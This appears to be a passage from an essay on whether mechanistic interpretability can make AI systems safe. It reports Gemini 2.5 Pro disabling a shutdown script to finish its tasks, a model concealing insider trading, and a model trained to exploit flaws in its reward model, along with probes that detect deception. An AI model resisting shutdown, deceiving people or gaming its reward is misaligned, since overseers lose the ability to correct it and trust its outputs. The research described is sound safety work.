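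Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour most simply without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the model's written reasoning, in which it seemed to prioritise finishing the problems over allowing the shutdown. When they changed the instructions to say clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model complied.

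Their explanation describes in plain terms what the model was trying to do, and it correctly predicted the effect of new instructions. It doesn't mention features or circuits, and Newell would have recognised it as an explanation at the level of knowledge and goals. But it depended on written reasoning, which can omit or misrepresent what caused an answer.

The main danger of judging methods by present tasks is that success on them may not predict success on later ones. A probe can beat an algorithmic explanation at detecting requests that people already know are harmful and still be no help with a problem nobody has thought of. Nanda and colleagues leave room for open-ended exploration, as long as researchers eventually test their findings on something that matters. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the claim that describing a network's stages is useful needs this kind of test.

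### Building networks with simpler insides

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a network's training method may determine whether it has a readable program.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people developed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from slightly altered versions. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

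The bred and conventionally trained networks produced almost identical pictures but worked differently inside. In a bred network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye without changing the rest of the face. Changing a weight in the conventionally trained version usually distorted the whole picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because each piece also affects things it shouldn't.

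If large models are like this, a researcher who found and repaired one copy of a faulty rule might leave others in place. But drawing a single skull doesn't require a network to represent the mouth as something that can open. Language models learn from text in which the same things appear in many combinations, and replacing the representation of France with that of China inside one model changed its answers to several questions. That is hard to explain if everything in a large model is fractured. Kumar and colleagues present fracture in large models as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

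Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce the opposite result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, in some cases all but about one in a thousand, so each unit could affect only a few others. They then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on 20 simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

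One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the right mark. In Python, a programming language, text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The model's circuit works in steps:

1. Early units detect that there is a quotation mark and record whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
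3. The model outputs a closing mark of that type.

The type of mark is clearly a stage in the computation. The circuit could do the task when the researchers replaced all activations outside it with their averages, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two when one list is inside another. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text instead of counting the brackets exactly, and the model closes both lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they used this to make the model fail. An algorithmic description thus led them to find a flaw that the model's successes would not have revealed.

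Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with similar abilities, so nobody could currently build a leading model this way. They have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, hoping to use the sparse model to interpret the ordinary one, but this work is at an early stage.

The results show that a network can sometimes be made to have an intermediate algorithmic level. They don't show that ordinary models work in stages, because the researchers' training pushed these networks towards small circuits and ordinary training does not. A company that needed to understand a small part of an important system might accept the extra computation needed to build that part this way, even if building the rest the same way would take too much.

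### What safety requires

People often defend mechanistic interpretability as a way to make AI systems safe. But making them safe involves several tasks, and some require much less understanding of the systems than others.

The easiest task is to detect something we already know how to describe. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama 3.3, using examples where they had told the model to be honest or dishonest. They then tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

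Detecting deception with a probe doesn't require an algorithmic level. The probe only has to detect something that accompanies deception, whether or not the model uses it as a step. But that correlation has to hold in the cases that matter, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't think their probe was reliable enough to serve as a robust defence. False alarms would also be a problem at scale, since a 1% false positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations.

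Predicting behaviour in new conditions is harder. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that we can't rely on testing alone, because there are far too many possible inputs, and that we need to understand how a system's parts work together. Their example is CLIP, which would identify an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have revealed this. Researchers could explain the error once they found units in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

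This is a good example of why it helps to look inside a network, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Kästner and Crook's. One kind of unit was enough to explain the mistake, so the researchers didn't need to identify a series of steps or know how CLIP worked as a whole.

A more complicated case is a model that researchers trained to have a hidden goal. Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers invented a set of flaws in these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and trained the model to exploit some of them. It then began to exploit others that it had encountered only in written descriptions. For example, it ended its poems with a verse about the poem itself.

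Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that represented the flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one after they removed the labels that marked the texts as conversations. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. So they had found a cause shared by several behaviours, and someone who knew about it could predict others of the same kind.

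They also found a case where such a prediction could fail. When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, most of the support for that answer came from other features related to recipes. Training seemed to have given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate, separate from its general tendency to seek high scores from the reward model. Suppressing the features for the flaws still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a repair aimed only at the general tendency might not remove the chocolate habit in other recipes.

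An algorithmic level is valuable for predictions of this sort, and sometimes the best option, but it isn't always required. The task alone was enough to predict GPT-4's trouble with uncommon numbers. An intermediate stage is much more useful when we want to know which apparently different cases will fail together. For instance, a hidden goal may affect both poems and legal advice.

The most demanding job for interpretability is to guarantee that a model will never do something. A partial explanation isn't enough, because the forbidden behaviour might come from the part it leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. In his talk, Olah makes the same point about networks that pack more features into their activations than they have units. He thinks that until researchers can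 separate those features, there will always be a chance of unknown behaviour suddenly appearing.

In principle, a guarantee doesn't require an algorithmic level either. We could prove that a network adds every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 correctly by running it on all 10,000 pairs. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, has 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs. A proof has to cover huge numbers of them at once, so it has to rely on some regularity in how the network processes them.

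Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They wrote computer-checked proofs that a network would get at least a certain share of its answers right. Some proofs used little more than brute force, while others relied on an explanation of how the network found the largest number. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of it gave a stronger guarantee. But the explanations ignored small irregularities in the weights, which added up and weakened the guarantees.

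An algorithmic level may therefore be necessary in practice for guarantees about large models, though nobody has shown that it is. It wouldn't be sufficient, because an explanation also has to account for everything else in the network that could affect the result. With current methods, two-fifths of the influence in an attribution graph may pass through nodes that nobody can interpret. Such a graph may be enough to explain why a model answered "Austin", but it falls far short of proving that the model will never help someone make a weapon.
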